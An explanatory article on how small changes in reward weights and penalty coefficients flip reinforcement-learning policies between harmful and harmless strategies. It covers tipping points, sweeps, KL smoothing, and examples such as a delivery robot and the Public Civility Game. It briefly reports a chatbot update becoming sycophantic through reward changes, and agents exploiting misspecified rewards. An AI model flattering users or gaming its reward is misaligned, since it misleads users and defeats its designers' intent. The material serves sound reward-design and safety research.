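# How small changes in reward weights switch trained policies between harmful and harmless behaviour

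## What is a reward weight, and what does it mean for behaviour to flip?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation with a user. It receives numerical rewards for its actions, and training changes it so that it earns more reward. Most designers build the reward from several parts, such as points for finishing a task and deductions for damage, and multiply each part by a reward weight before adding them up. At certain values of a weight, the most rewarding behaviour switches from harmful to harmless, so a small change in that weight can greatly change what the agent learns to do.

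Reward weights also matter in widely used products. An April 2025 update made the chatbot model GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it believed the update's combined changes, including a new reward signal from user feedback, had weakened the primary signal that had been limiting flattery.

### From rewards to a weighted sum

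A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. Most environments involve chance, so a policy's return means its average over many attempts. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. "Strategy" is used more loosely for a recognisable kind of policy, such as going round an obstacle instead of through it. Many policies that differ in detail can share one strategy.

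The parts of a reward are its components. In robot control, as Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, typical components are progress on the task, the cost of using the motors and the smoothness of the motion. Designers often combine them linearly, which means that they multiply each component by its weight and add the results. The simplest case that can go wrong has two components:

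total score = task return − λ × harm cost

The harm cost is the average amount of harm a policy causes, as measured by a signal the designer chooses. The weight λ (lambda) is the penalty coefficient, which is the number of points subtracted from the task return for each unit of harm.

Designers add such penalties because a training algorithm needs a single ranking of policies, and a reward for the task alone ranks a careful policy and a reckless one only by speed or output. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The operator wants to generate power, meet the farmers' demand for water and avoid floods, so the designer gives a positive reward for power output, a negative one for each step in which irrigation falls short, and a large penalty for a flood. These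 rewards combine into one number that any standard algorithm can maximise.

The method does not supply the size of the penalty. The usual way to find it is to train an agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again, which Hayes and colleagues call "semi-blind". They also warn that outcomes need not change in proportion to weights, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power output. Yet trial and error appears to be normal practice. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) corresponded with researchers who had trained driving agents. Those who described their process, covering eight publications, had all written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or components by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

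### Two strategies and a tie at 1.5

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a crowded walkway, which earns 10 points of task return per shift and causes 2 units of harm (say, two collisions with pedestrians). It can also take a longer route, which earns 7 points and causes no harm. Under the weighted sum, the harmful strategy scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one scores 7 whatever λ is. They tie when 10 − 2λ = 7, which gives λ = 1.5.

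| Penalty coefficient λ | Score of harmful strategy | Score of harmless strategy | Harm under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 7.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 6.8 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1.4 does not reduce the harm done by a perfectly optimised robot at all. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 eliminates the harm, because the robot switches to a route on which it hits no one, but also lowers task return by 3 points. Further increases make no difference. This abrupt change is what it means for behaviour to flip, and the value 1.5 is a tipping point. The best available total score falls only from 7.2 to 7 as λ goes from 1.4 to 1.6, so someone who watched only that score would get little warning of the flip.

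The jump happens because the robot has only two strategies, whose scores are straight lines in λ that cross at one point. If the robot could also slow down by varying amounts near pedestrians, its harm might fall gradually as λ rose.

### What a sweep measures

Nobody knows the 10, the 7 and the 2 in advance for a realistic task. Researchers look for tipping points by running a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in one or more reward weights. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a sweep on eight simulated robot tasks. In four of them a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a robot with legs runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task they trained agents at 25 fixed penalty coefficients between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with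 ten random seeds per coefficient, for a total of 2,000 runs. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the agent's starting parameters. For each run they averaged the return and the cost over the last 5% of training.

The most direct plot of such a sweep shows task return and harm cost as two curves against the penalty coefficient. With perfect optimisation, both curves for the robot with two routes would be flat except for a single drop at 1.5. But the averaged and smoothed curves in Spoor and colleagues' experiments mostly slope downwards, and their shapes and scales differ a good deal between tasks. A second plot shows return against cost, without the coefficient. Its upper edge approximates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has both a higher task return and a lower harm cost.

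Behaviour can flip even when the curve in the first plot is smooth. If seven of ten robots trained at λ = 1.55 have settled on the long route and three still cut through the walkway, the average harm is 0.6 units, although no single robot causes 0.6. As λ rises, more of the ten switch to the long route, so the average falls gradually even though each robot's harm drops abruptly. The average could look the same if every robot gradually became more careful, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at individual runs rather than averages over seeds.

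Sweeps usually vary one weight and hold the rest fixed, so their results depend on those fixed values. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) covers simulated people who reach for targets, with a reward made of a bonus for success, a term for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. Training could fail at distance weights of 1 or less with one effort formula, and at 0.2 or less with another. Effort weights of about 2 or more also tended to lower success rates. The threshold for one weight can therefore move when a designer changes a different term.

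### Three meanings of "threshold"

Papers and engineers use the word "threshold" for at least three different values of the penalty coefficient, and the three can lie far apart.

The *optimal tipping point* is the coefficient at which the optimal policy changes from one strategy to another. It is 1.5 for the delivery robot, and it depends only on the environment and the reward, not on the training algorithm. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports a stark case in which an agent was given separate penalties for each time step, for accelerating backwards and for accelerating forwards. In the three settings where the weight on time was zero, the agent learned to do nothing. This policy was optimal, because without a time penalty, an agent that never accelerates receives no penalty.

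The *learned tipping point* is the coefficient at which the policy that training actually produces changes strategy. Training can stop short of the optimum. Murphy notes that policy gradient methods, a common class of algorithms that improve a policy in small steps, provably reach a local optimum for many kinds of policy. No small change improves a policy at a local optimum, but a quite different policy may still score higher. At λ = 1.6, the delivery robot scores only 0.2 points less by staying on the walkway, and if it found that route early, it may never try the other one long enough to learn that it scores higher.

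Errors in the opposite direction happen too. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that a heavy collision penalty will keep a driving agent at a standstill because it drives too poorly for moving to be worth the risk. In the delivery example, a half-trained robot might earn 5 points on the long route and still cause 1 unit of harm there. At λ = 6 its total is −1, so standing still scores better, at 0, even though a practised robot on the same route would score 7. This looks like the idle agent with no time penalty, but here the inaction is a failure of learning, and better training could fix it without changing the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value as the driving improves.

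The *limit crossing* is the coefficient at which a measured rate or amount of harm falls below a chosen limit. Spoor and colleagues define their best fixed coefficient this way, as the one where the cost curve meets the limit, and they stress that it changes with both the task and the limit. The ten delivery robots from earlier, with an average harm of 0.6, pass if the limit is 1 and fail if it is 0.5. Two people who chose these different limits would therefore report different thresholds from the same data, and both could be right.

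Whether a coefficient crosses a limit is also judged by its average cost. When Spoor and colleagues used the coefficient they had selected for a cost limit of 400 on a simulated walking robot, the mean cost was 410, with a standard deviation of 319 across the ten seeds. On one navigation task, the coefficient for a limit of 25 gave a mean cost of 4.75. They attribute small departures from the plotted frontier to the smoothing of the curves, but because costs vary between seeds, a coefficient with an acceptable average can still produce individual policies well over the limit.

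Other selection rules give different coefficients. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes coefficients whose return is clearly below the return with no penalty, then uses the one with the lowest violation rate among the rest. This rule selected 0.3 in one environment, 1 in another and 10 in a third. In a fourth, no tested coefficient met the return requirement, so the experiments used the one that came closest. Because the rule puts task return ahead of reducing harm, the selected coefficient doesn't measure how much penalty is needed to stop the harm.

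### When the weight is wrong, and when something else is

A reward is misspecified when maximising it leads to behaviour the designer did not want. This can happen even when the reward has the right components, if their relative weights are wrong.

Knox and colleagues devised a simple test that can expose such errors. They took published rewards for driving agents and compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well and crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could do the sum, seven gave the higher total to the crash. Whatever those rewards deducted for the collision, it did not outweigh the rest. For the two that gave the higher total to the parked car, they then worked out how rare crashes would have to be before driving scored the same as staying parked. This is the same kind of tie as the one at 1.5, with the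 frequency of accidents as the unknown in place of the coefficient. The other seven have no such tie, because under them driving outscores staying parked even when a crash halfway is certain. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the standard of the road hardly applies.)

Leaving a component out of the reward is a different fault from giving it the wrong weight. If a driving reward has no term for passenger comfort, two trips that differ only in comfort get the same score, and hard braking carries no penalty. In the formula, this is the same as giving comfort a weight of zero, but fixing it is harder than increasing a weight because somebody has to notice the omission and find a way to measure comfort.

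A component can also measure the wrong thing. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Among the driving rewards, Knox and colleagues found a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Raising the weight on a component like that makes the problem worse.

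Measurement errors also shift tipping points, so they are easy to mistake for badly chosen weights. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors register only half of its collisions. The harmful strategy's counted harm is then 1 and its score is 10 − λ, so the two strategies tie at λ = 3 instead of 1.5. A designer who had correctly calculated the tie at 1.5 and set λ = 2 to be safe would get a robot that cuts through the walkway, because doing so scores 8 and the harmless strategy scores 7. If the sensors register none of the collisions, the harmful strategy scores 10 at every λ, and a sweep over λ would show zero measured harm throughout, even though the robot was hitting two people a shift.

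## Why can a tiny change in a weight change the whole strategy?

The delivery robot's policies tied at λ = 1.5 because their score lines crossed there, and the same analysis works for any number of policies. A policy with task return R and harm cost C has a total score of R − λC. Neither R nor C depends on λ, because the coefficient affects how the designer scores a policy and not what that policy does. Plotted against λ, the score is therefore a straight line that starts at R and falls by C for every unit of λ. The more harm a policy causes, the steeper its line, and a policy that causes no harm has a flat one.

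### The highest line

Perfect optimisation picks the policy whose line is highest at the chosen λ. These highest points form the upper envelope of the lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that the envelope is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight segments whose slope never decreases from left to right. The best policy stays the same along each segment and changes at the optimal tipping points, the corners where two segments meet.

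Suppose the delivery robot has a third option, driving through the walkway at half speed, which earns 9 points and causes 1 unit of harm.

| λ | Walkway, full speed (10 − 2λ) | Walkway, half speed (9 − λ) | Long route (7) | Harm under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7 | 0 |

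There are now two tipping points, at 1 and 2, instead of one at 1.5. The best score is continuous at both because the old and new lines meet there, but its slope changes abruptly. Along each segment, the slope equals minus the harm cost of the best policy, so the harm jumps at each tipping point.

Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, prove the same pattern for a quite different problem. Their controller decides which of several sources to sample and send over an unreliable channel, and each transmission adds a penalty of λ. The controller minimises the total penalty instead of maximising a score, so the envelope is concave instead of convex. As λ rises, the lowest total penalty follows straight segments that meet at corners. The frequency of transmissions stays constant along each segment and drops at each corner. Luo and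 Pappas warn that the policies on either side of a drop "can behave quite differently".

Geometry also helps explain why the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its long-run average costs. In a finite environment these points fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, and every weighted sum has an optimum at one of its vertices. The weights set a direction, and the optimal vertex is the one furthest in that direction. A small change in the weights usually leaves the same vertex furthest out, but if a neighbouring vertex is almost as far out, the same small change can make that one optimal instead.

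Neighbouring policies can have almost identical rules. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves, for a problem that trades the freshness of information against a second cost, that two optimal policies at the critical multiplier need differ in only one state, meaning one situation in which the agent chooses an action. For the delivery robot, that state could be the junction where it either turns onto the walkway or drives on. Its rules for every other situation might stay the same, but it now meets different situations, so its whole route changes.

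Some environments have no such jump. Suppose the robot can choose any speed on the walkway, and a speed that causes C units of harm earns 7 + 3C − 0.75C² points. As in the original example, causing no harm earns 7 points and causing 2 units earns 10. Under the penalty, the best C is now (3 − λ)/1.5, so harm falls steadily from 2 at λ = 0 to 0 at λ = 3. Moving λ from 1.4 to 1.6 lowers it only from 1.07 to 0.93. A flip happens only when no strategy between the two scores well enough to become the best choice.

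### Why harm never rises under exact optimisation

The picture suggests that a larger penalty never leads to more harm, and the proof takes a few lines. Take two coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂, with λ₂ the larger. Let policy 1, with return R₁ and harm C₁, be optimal at λ₁, and let policy 2, with R₂ and C₂, be optimal at λ₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own coefficient:

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

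R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is positive, so C₁ is at least as large as C₂, and harm has not risen. Substituting this into the first inequality shows that the task return cannot rise either if λ₁ is not negative. The proof needs no assumptions about the environment, and it still holds if the agent can choose only among policies that a particular neural network can represent.

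It does need both policies to be exact optima, and trained policies rarely are. If each policy may fall short of the best score by up to ε, each inequality weakens by ε, and the same addition gives

C₂ − C₁ ≤ 2ε/(λ₂ − λ₁).

When training is imperfect, harm can rise with the penalty, and the limit on that rise is higher when the two coefficients are closer together. The original two-route robot can reach this limit. A robot on the long route at λ = 1.4 and a robot on the walkway at λ = 1.6 are each 0.2 points short of the best score for their coefficient. A designer who trained these two would see harm go from 0 to 2 as the penalty rose. If a sweep measures the same harm that the penalty counts and shows it rising between neighbouring coefficients, the likely causes are imperfect training and chance.

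### The Policy Cliff theorems

A reward can change in many ways, and changing a weight is only one of them. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) examines how any small change in the reward affects the optimal policy. The argument is based on action values. An action's value in a given state is the expected return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. Xu assumes that the discount factor, γ (gamma), is at least 0 and less than 1.

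Action values change smoothly with the reward. If no single reward changes by more than δ, an action's value can change by at most δ from the immediate reward, γδ from the next one, γ²δ from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100δ.

The choice of action can change more abruptly. An optimal agent takes an action with the highest value. A small enough change in the reward cannot make a clearly worse action one of the best, but it can break a tie, so that an action that was tied for best no longer is. Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action and this stays true for all nearby rewards. If the agent also has a finite list of actions, as a language model with a finite vocabulary does, a small enough change in the reward leaves its choice in any given state unchanged.

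The guarantee fails when actions tie. Xu's proof starts with a state in which actions a and b tie for best and the agent picks a. It raises the value of b by a tiny amount ε and keeps the values of the other tied actions fixed. It then uses the equation that links each value to the reward and the values of the next states to find rewards that would produce these new values. Those rewards differ from the originals by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet b is now the only best action, so an optimal agent has to switch to it. Randomising between tied actions does not avoid the jump, because a policy that divides its choices evenly among m tied actions must move a fraction (m − 1)/m of its probability to b, which is at least half, however small ε is.

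The theorem guarantees that some small change to the reward causes a jump, but not that a small change to a particular weight does. Changing the penalty coefficient λ breaks a tie between two policies only if they cause different amounts of harm. Tied policies that cause the same harm also have the same return, so they tie at every λ. The walkway and the long route differ by 2 units of harm, so any move away from λ = 1.5 breaks their tie. Some jumps may also be unimportant, such as a switch between two words that mean the same thing.

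### From exact ties to near-ties

With two routes, an exact tie occurs at a single value of λ, which a designer would hit only by accident. Exact ties are much more common when rewards are coarse. Xu points out that if a language model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, many ways of reaching the answer earn the same reward. Any small extra term, such as a penalty on length, then determines which of them earns the most.

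Near-ties are different because Xu's bound limits how far a small reward change can move the action values. Suppose the best action's value exceeds the next best by a gap g. Changing the rewards by at most δ per step shifts each value by at most δ/(1 − γ), so it cannot reverse their order unless δ is at least g(1 − γ)/2. For a gap of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.001 per step. The optimal policy near a tie is therefore stable under small enough changes, but the guaranteed margin can be very small.

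The theorems describe optimal policies, but actual training algorithms estimate their updates from small random samples, and Xu acknowledges that the theory leaves out this noise. Xu's own training runs shifted noticeably after a slight change to one reward model, but Xu also acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple model of what training does near a tie. They treat it as a repeated choice among finished outcomes and assume that it follows the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, exactly. For two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities then changes at the rate

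pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, the more frequent of two equally good outcomes gets the larger push as long as both are better than average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that exact ties are unstable and that random starting conditions or sampling noise break them immediately. They also trained agents on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a training method often used for language models, and another method called FlowRL both put most of the probability on one region, even though both included a bonus for randomness.

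For the robot with two routes, the formula simplifies to 2pq times the difference in score, where p and q are the probabilities of the routes. The better route always gains, but slowly near the tie. The difference in score is 0.2 at λ = 1.6 and 3 at λ = 3, so learning is 15 times slower at 1.6 from the same starting point. A robot that starts out taking the walkway 99% of the time also learns about 25 times more slowly at first than one that starts with even odds. The theory of exact ties therefore predicts the tipping point of the optimal policy correctly, but near that point it is a poor guide to where a training run of limited length ends up, because the result can depend on the robot's starting policy and on chance.

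### How a KL or entropy term turns the step into a slope

Reinforcement learning for language models often subtracts a penalty from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from its earlier version. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, multiplied by a KL coefficient β (beta). With this penalty, the optimal policy no longer puts all its probability on the highest score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that the optimal probability of an output is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). A low score therefore makes an output less likely but never reduces its probability to zero.

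Applying this to a harmful and a harmless strategy, taking the ratio of their probabilities and then the logarithm, gives

log-odds of harm = starting log-odds + (extra return − λ × extra harm)/β.

The odds of harm are the probability of the harmful strategy divided by that of the harmless one, so log-odds of 0 mean 50%. "Extra" means the harmful strategy's amount minus the harmless one's. If the robot picks one of its two routes at the start of each shift, the extra return is 3 and the extra harm is 2. (The formula is exact when all outputs that belong to one strategy have the same score.)

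| λ | No KL term | β = 0.1, even starting odds | β = 1, even starting odds | β = 0.1, harm starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 65% | 80% |
| 1.4 | 100% | 88% | 55% | 7% |
| 1.5 | tie | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 12% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0% | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The percentages are the share of shifts on which the optimal robot takes the walkway. With β = 0.1, raising the penalty from 1.4 to 1.6 cuts that share from 88% to 12%, which is a steep fall but no longer a sudden jump. With β = 1, the same change barely matters. With even starting odds, the share falls from 90% to 10% over a range of λ equal to about 4.4β divided by the extra harm. That range is 0.22 for β = 0.1 and 2.2 for β = 1.

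How much a given β smooths the step depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so the step remains almost intact. Xu's language-model runs also used 0.001, and Lambert's course slides show a run of the open model OLMo 2 with a coefficient of 0, which removes the smoothing entirely.

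The starting odds shift the midpoint of the slope, where harm reaches 50%. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

midpoint λ = (extra return + β × starting log-odds)/extra harm.

For β = 0.1, the midpoint is 1.27 if the robot originally took the walkway on 1% of shifts, and 1.73 if it did so on 99%. Raising β to 1 moves the 99% midpoint to 3.8. A model that starts out harmful therefore needs a larger penalty, and a stronger KL term increases the difference. At exactly 1.5 the two scores are equal, so for any positive β the KL term settles Xu's ties by keeping the optimal odds equal to the original model's.

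The KL coefficient can also have tipping points. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two good outputs, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but a higher original probability. Their formula predicted that the preference would switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Changing β can also switch a policy from harmless to harmful behaviour. In the last column of the table, a robot that originally took the walkway on 1% of shifts does so on 7% at λ = 1.4. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the penalty raises the figure to almost 100%.

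An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly, and acts like a KL term whose original model picks every action equally often. Xu proves that if the bonus has weight α (alpha), changing the rewards by at most δ moves at most a fraction δ/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. The policy therefore can't jump suddenly as the rewards change, but it can still shift very steeply. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 500δ, which allows a reward change of 0.001 to move up to half of the probability.

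Because of the smoothing, the policy still does some harm beyond the tipping point. In the table, a robot with β = 1 takes the walkway on 5% of shifts at λ = 3, whereas an exact optimiser without the KL term would never take it.

A fixed KL term also stops smoothing once the scores are far enough apart. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that nearly all the probability goes to one strategy when the reward gap divided by β passes a finite threshold. If the robot starts with even odds, one strategy gets 99% of the probability when this ratio reaches about 4.6. Huang and colleagues also trained language models on reasoning problems, and accuracy eventually collapsed both with and without a KL penalty. They attribute this to the loss of alternative ways of solving problems. The result concerns accuracy, not harm, but it is evidence that a KL term may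 fail to preserve several strategies in real training.

A trained model may also end up more one-sided than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of outputs, a small β drives it towards a few outputs that earn the reward, because such a narrow policy is easy to learn. This prediction is qualitative, so it does not specify how small β must be.

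### Moderate policies that no weight selects

The half-speed robot was the best choice between λ = 1 and λ = 2 because it earned 9 points. Suppose instead that driving slowly wastes more time, so the robot earns only 8 points at half speed and still causes 1 unit of harm. Half speed beats full speed only if 8 − λ > 10 − 2λ, which means λ > 2. It beats the long route only if 8 − λ > 7, which means λ < 1. No value of λ meets both conditions, so half speed is never the best choice. As λ rises past 1.5, the best strategy jumps from 2 units of harm to none, even though a designer might well have preferred half speed.

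A plot of task return against harm shows why. The half-speed policy is on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the other two policies has both a higher return and less harm. But it lies below the straight line between the long route (7 points, no harm) and full speed (10 points, 2 units of harm), which passes through 8.5 points at 1 unit of harm. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a straight ruler onto the points from above, at an angle set by λ. At any angle, the ruler touches only the outer points, so no λ selects the half-speed policy.

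In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number, has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. They supported the argument with three test problems whose frontiers were known. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as well known that linear weights miss any solution off the convex hull, which Hayes and colleagues define as the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Testing more closely spaced weights does not help, because the missing policies are not best for any choice of weights.

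Allowing policies to randomise changes which ones are on the frontier. A robot that takes the walkway at full speed on two shifts out of five, and the long route on the other three, averages 8.2 points and 0.8 units of harm. It earns more points and does less harm than the half-speed robot, so half speed is no longer on the frontier. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, in general, solving for every choice of linear weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies if policies may randomise, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic (always taking the same action in the same state).

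In practice this gives a designer less control than it seems to. At λ = 1.5, every mixture of the two routes has the same total score, from always taking the walkway to never taking it, so the optimiser may return any of them, not necessarily the one with 0.8 units of harm. At any other λ, one of the pure strategies scores highest. A mixture also gets its moderate average by alternating between extremes, with two collisions on some shifts and none on others. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the Pareto frontier is based on expected returns, so it does not distinguish this pattern from a steady rate with the same average.

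A KL term can keep the moderate policy the most likely one if the original model already chose it more often than the alternatives. At λ = 1.5, half speed scores 6.5 and each of the other two options scores 7. Half speed stays more likely than either of them if the original model chose it more than e^(0.5/β) times as often as each, which is about 1.6 times for β = 1 and 148 times for β = 0.1. A robot that originally drove at half speed ten times as often as it took either alternative would mostly stay moderate at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it would nearly always choose one of the extremes.

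## How are exact tipping points computed when the environment is known?

Tipping points can be calculated without a sweep if the environment is small and the designer has a complete model of it, with every state, every action and the probability of every outcome. A computer can then calculate any policy's return and harm cost without training an agent, and solving equations like 10 − 2λ = 7 gives the tipping points. The difficulty is knowing which policies to compare, because an environment with only 20 states and four actions in each has about a trillion deterministic policies.

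### The smallest sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, solve this problem with a method they call ethical embedding. The designer supplies a task reward and an ethical reward, and the method finds a weight w for the sum

total score = task return + w × ethical return.

The ethical reward combines a penalty for breaking a norm with a bonus for doing something praiseworthy. Without the bonus, the ethical return is minus the harm cost, and w is the penalty coefficient λ.

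Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it has the highest achievable return on both parts at once. Their target is the ethical policy with the highest task return. The method first computes the policies that are best for at least one positive w, those whose lines form the upper envelope. It then picks the one with the highest ethical return, which is the target. Finally, it solves for the values of w at which the target scores higher than all the others.

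Let the target have task return R* and ethical return E*, and let a rival have R and E. The target scores higher when

w > (R − R*)/(E* − E).

The numerator is how much more the rival scores on the task than the target does, and the denominator is how much worse it scores on ethics. The tipping point is the largest ratio over all rivals. For the delivery robot with the 9-point half-speed option, the target is the long route. The ratio is 3/2 = 1.5 for full speed and 2/1 = 2 for half speed, so the penalty has to exceed 2, as the table of its scores showed.

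Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment is finite and has at least one ethical policy. Any single unethical policy scores lower than the target policy once w is large enough. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and any weight above it makes the target score higher than all the unethical ones. The full method requires the target to score higher from every state, not only the starting one, which can raise the required weight.

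A finite tipping point may not exist when the robot has infinitely many options. Suppose the delivery robot can choose any amount of harm C and earns 7 + √C points. With a penalty of λ points per unit of harm, the best choice is C = 1/(4λ²), which is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 5. Harm keeps shrinking as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite penalty makes the harmless route best.

The other condition, that an ethical policy exists, always holds in a finite environment if the ethical reward only punishes harm, because some policy must cause the least harm. It can fail when the reward also includes praise. If a robot could only reach an injured person by knocking someone else over, no policy would both avoid the violation and earn the praise. The theorem would then not apply, and whether the robot knocked the person over would depend on the sizes of the penalty and the praise.

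### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small grid world called the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and garbage blocks the left agent's way. The left agent receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for each time step before that. It also receives an ethical reward of −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent and 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin. The other agent follows fixed rules.

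Only three policies are best for some weight. The unethical one throws the garbage at the other agent, the norm-abiding one moves it aside without hitting anyone, and the ethical one takes it to the bin.

| Policy | Task return | Return from violations | Return from praiseworthy acts | Total score | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w | below 0.24 |
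| Norm-abiding | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | above 0.7 |

The first switch comes where 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, which gives w = 0.24. The second comes where 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27, which gives w = 0.7. Only the first switch removes any harm. Between 0.24 and 0.7 the agent already leaves its neighbour alone, and above 0.7 it also uses the bin.

Any weight above 0.7 solves the problem as stated, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest 0.71, which is only 1.014 times the threshold. At 0.71 the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the norm-abiding one 2.27, so an error of 0.025 in either task return could reverse their order. The unethical policy scores far lower, at −2.43. A small error would therefore produce the norm-abiding agent, which leaves litter lying around, rather than the unethical one, which throws it at people. The switch that matters for harm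 is at 0.24, and 0.71 is almost three times that weight.

The discount factor shows how easily the small margin could disappear. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a discount factor γ of 0.7 for this game. The task returns in the table match that value if the three policies arrive after three, four and five steps. Going to the bin then delays arrival by one step, which costs γ⁴(1 + 20(1 − γ)) in task return, and the bin itself adds 10γ⁴ in ethical return. Dividing the first by the second gives the upper tipping point:

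w = (1 + 20(1 − γ))/10.

The tipping point is a weight of 0.7 when the discount factor γ is 0.7. It rises to 0.72 when γ is 0.69, so a weight of 0.71 is no longer enough. It drops to 0.3 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that discounts the future less gives up less by arriving late. A designer who changes the discount factor therefore has to recompute the weight, even though the discount factor looks like a technical setting of the learning algorithm.

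The scale of the rewards matters just as much. The 2022 paper also has a version of the game in which the ethical policy's ethical return is 0.24 instead of 2.4. In this version, the last switch moves from 0.7 to 7, and the suggested weight is 7.1. The first switch moves to 5.2, partly because the other two policies also have different returns. However, the paper's training run uses a weight of 0.71 and reports an ethical return of 2.4, both of which belong to the older scale. On the newer scale, a weight of 0.71 would make the unethical policy the best one.

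That run does show that a learning agent can find the better policy when two policies are almost equal in value. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value estimate for every action in every state, and settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. But Q-learning provably finds an optimal policy in a small finite environment if it trains for long enough, and few algorithms for larger problems have that guarantee.

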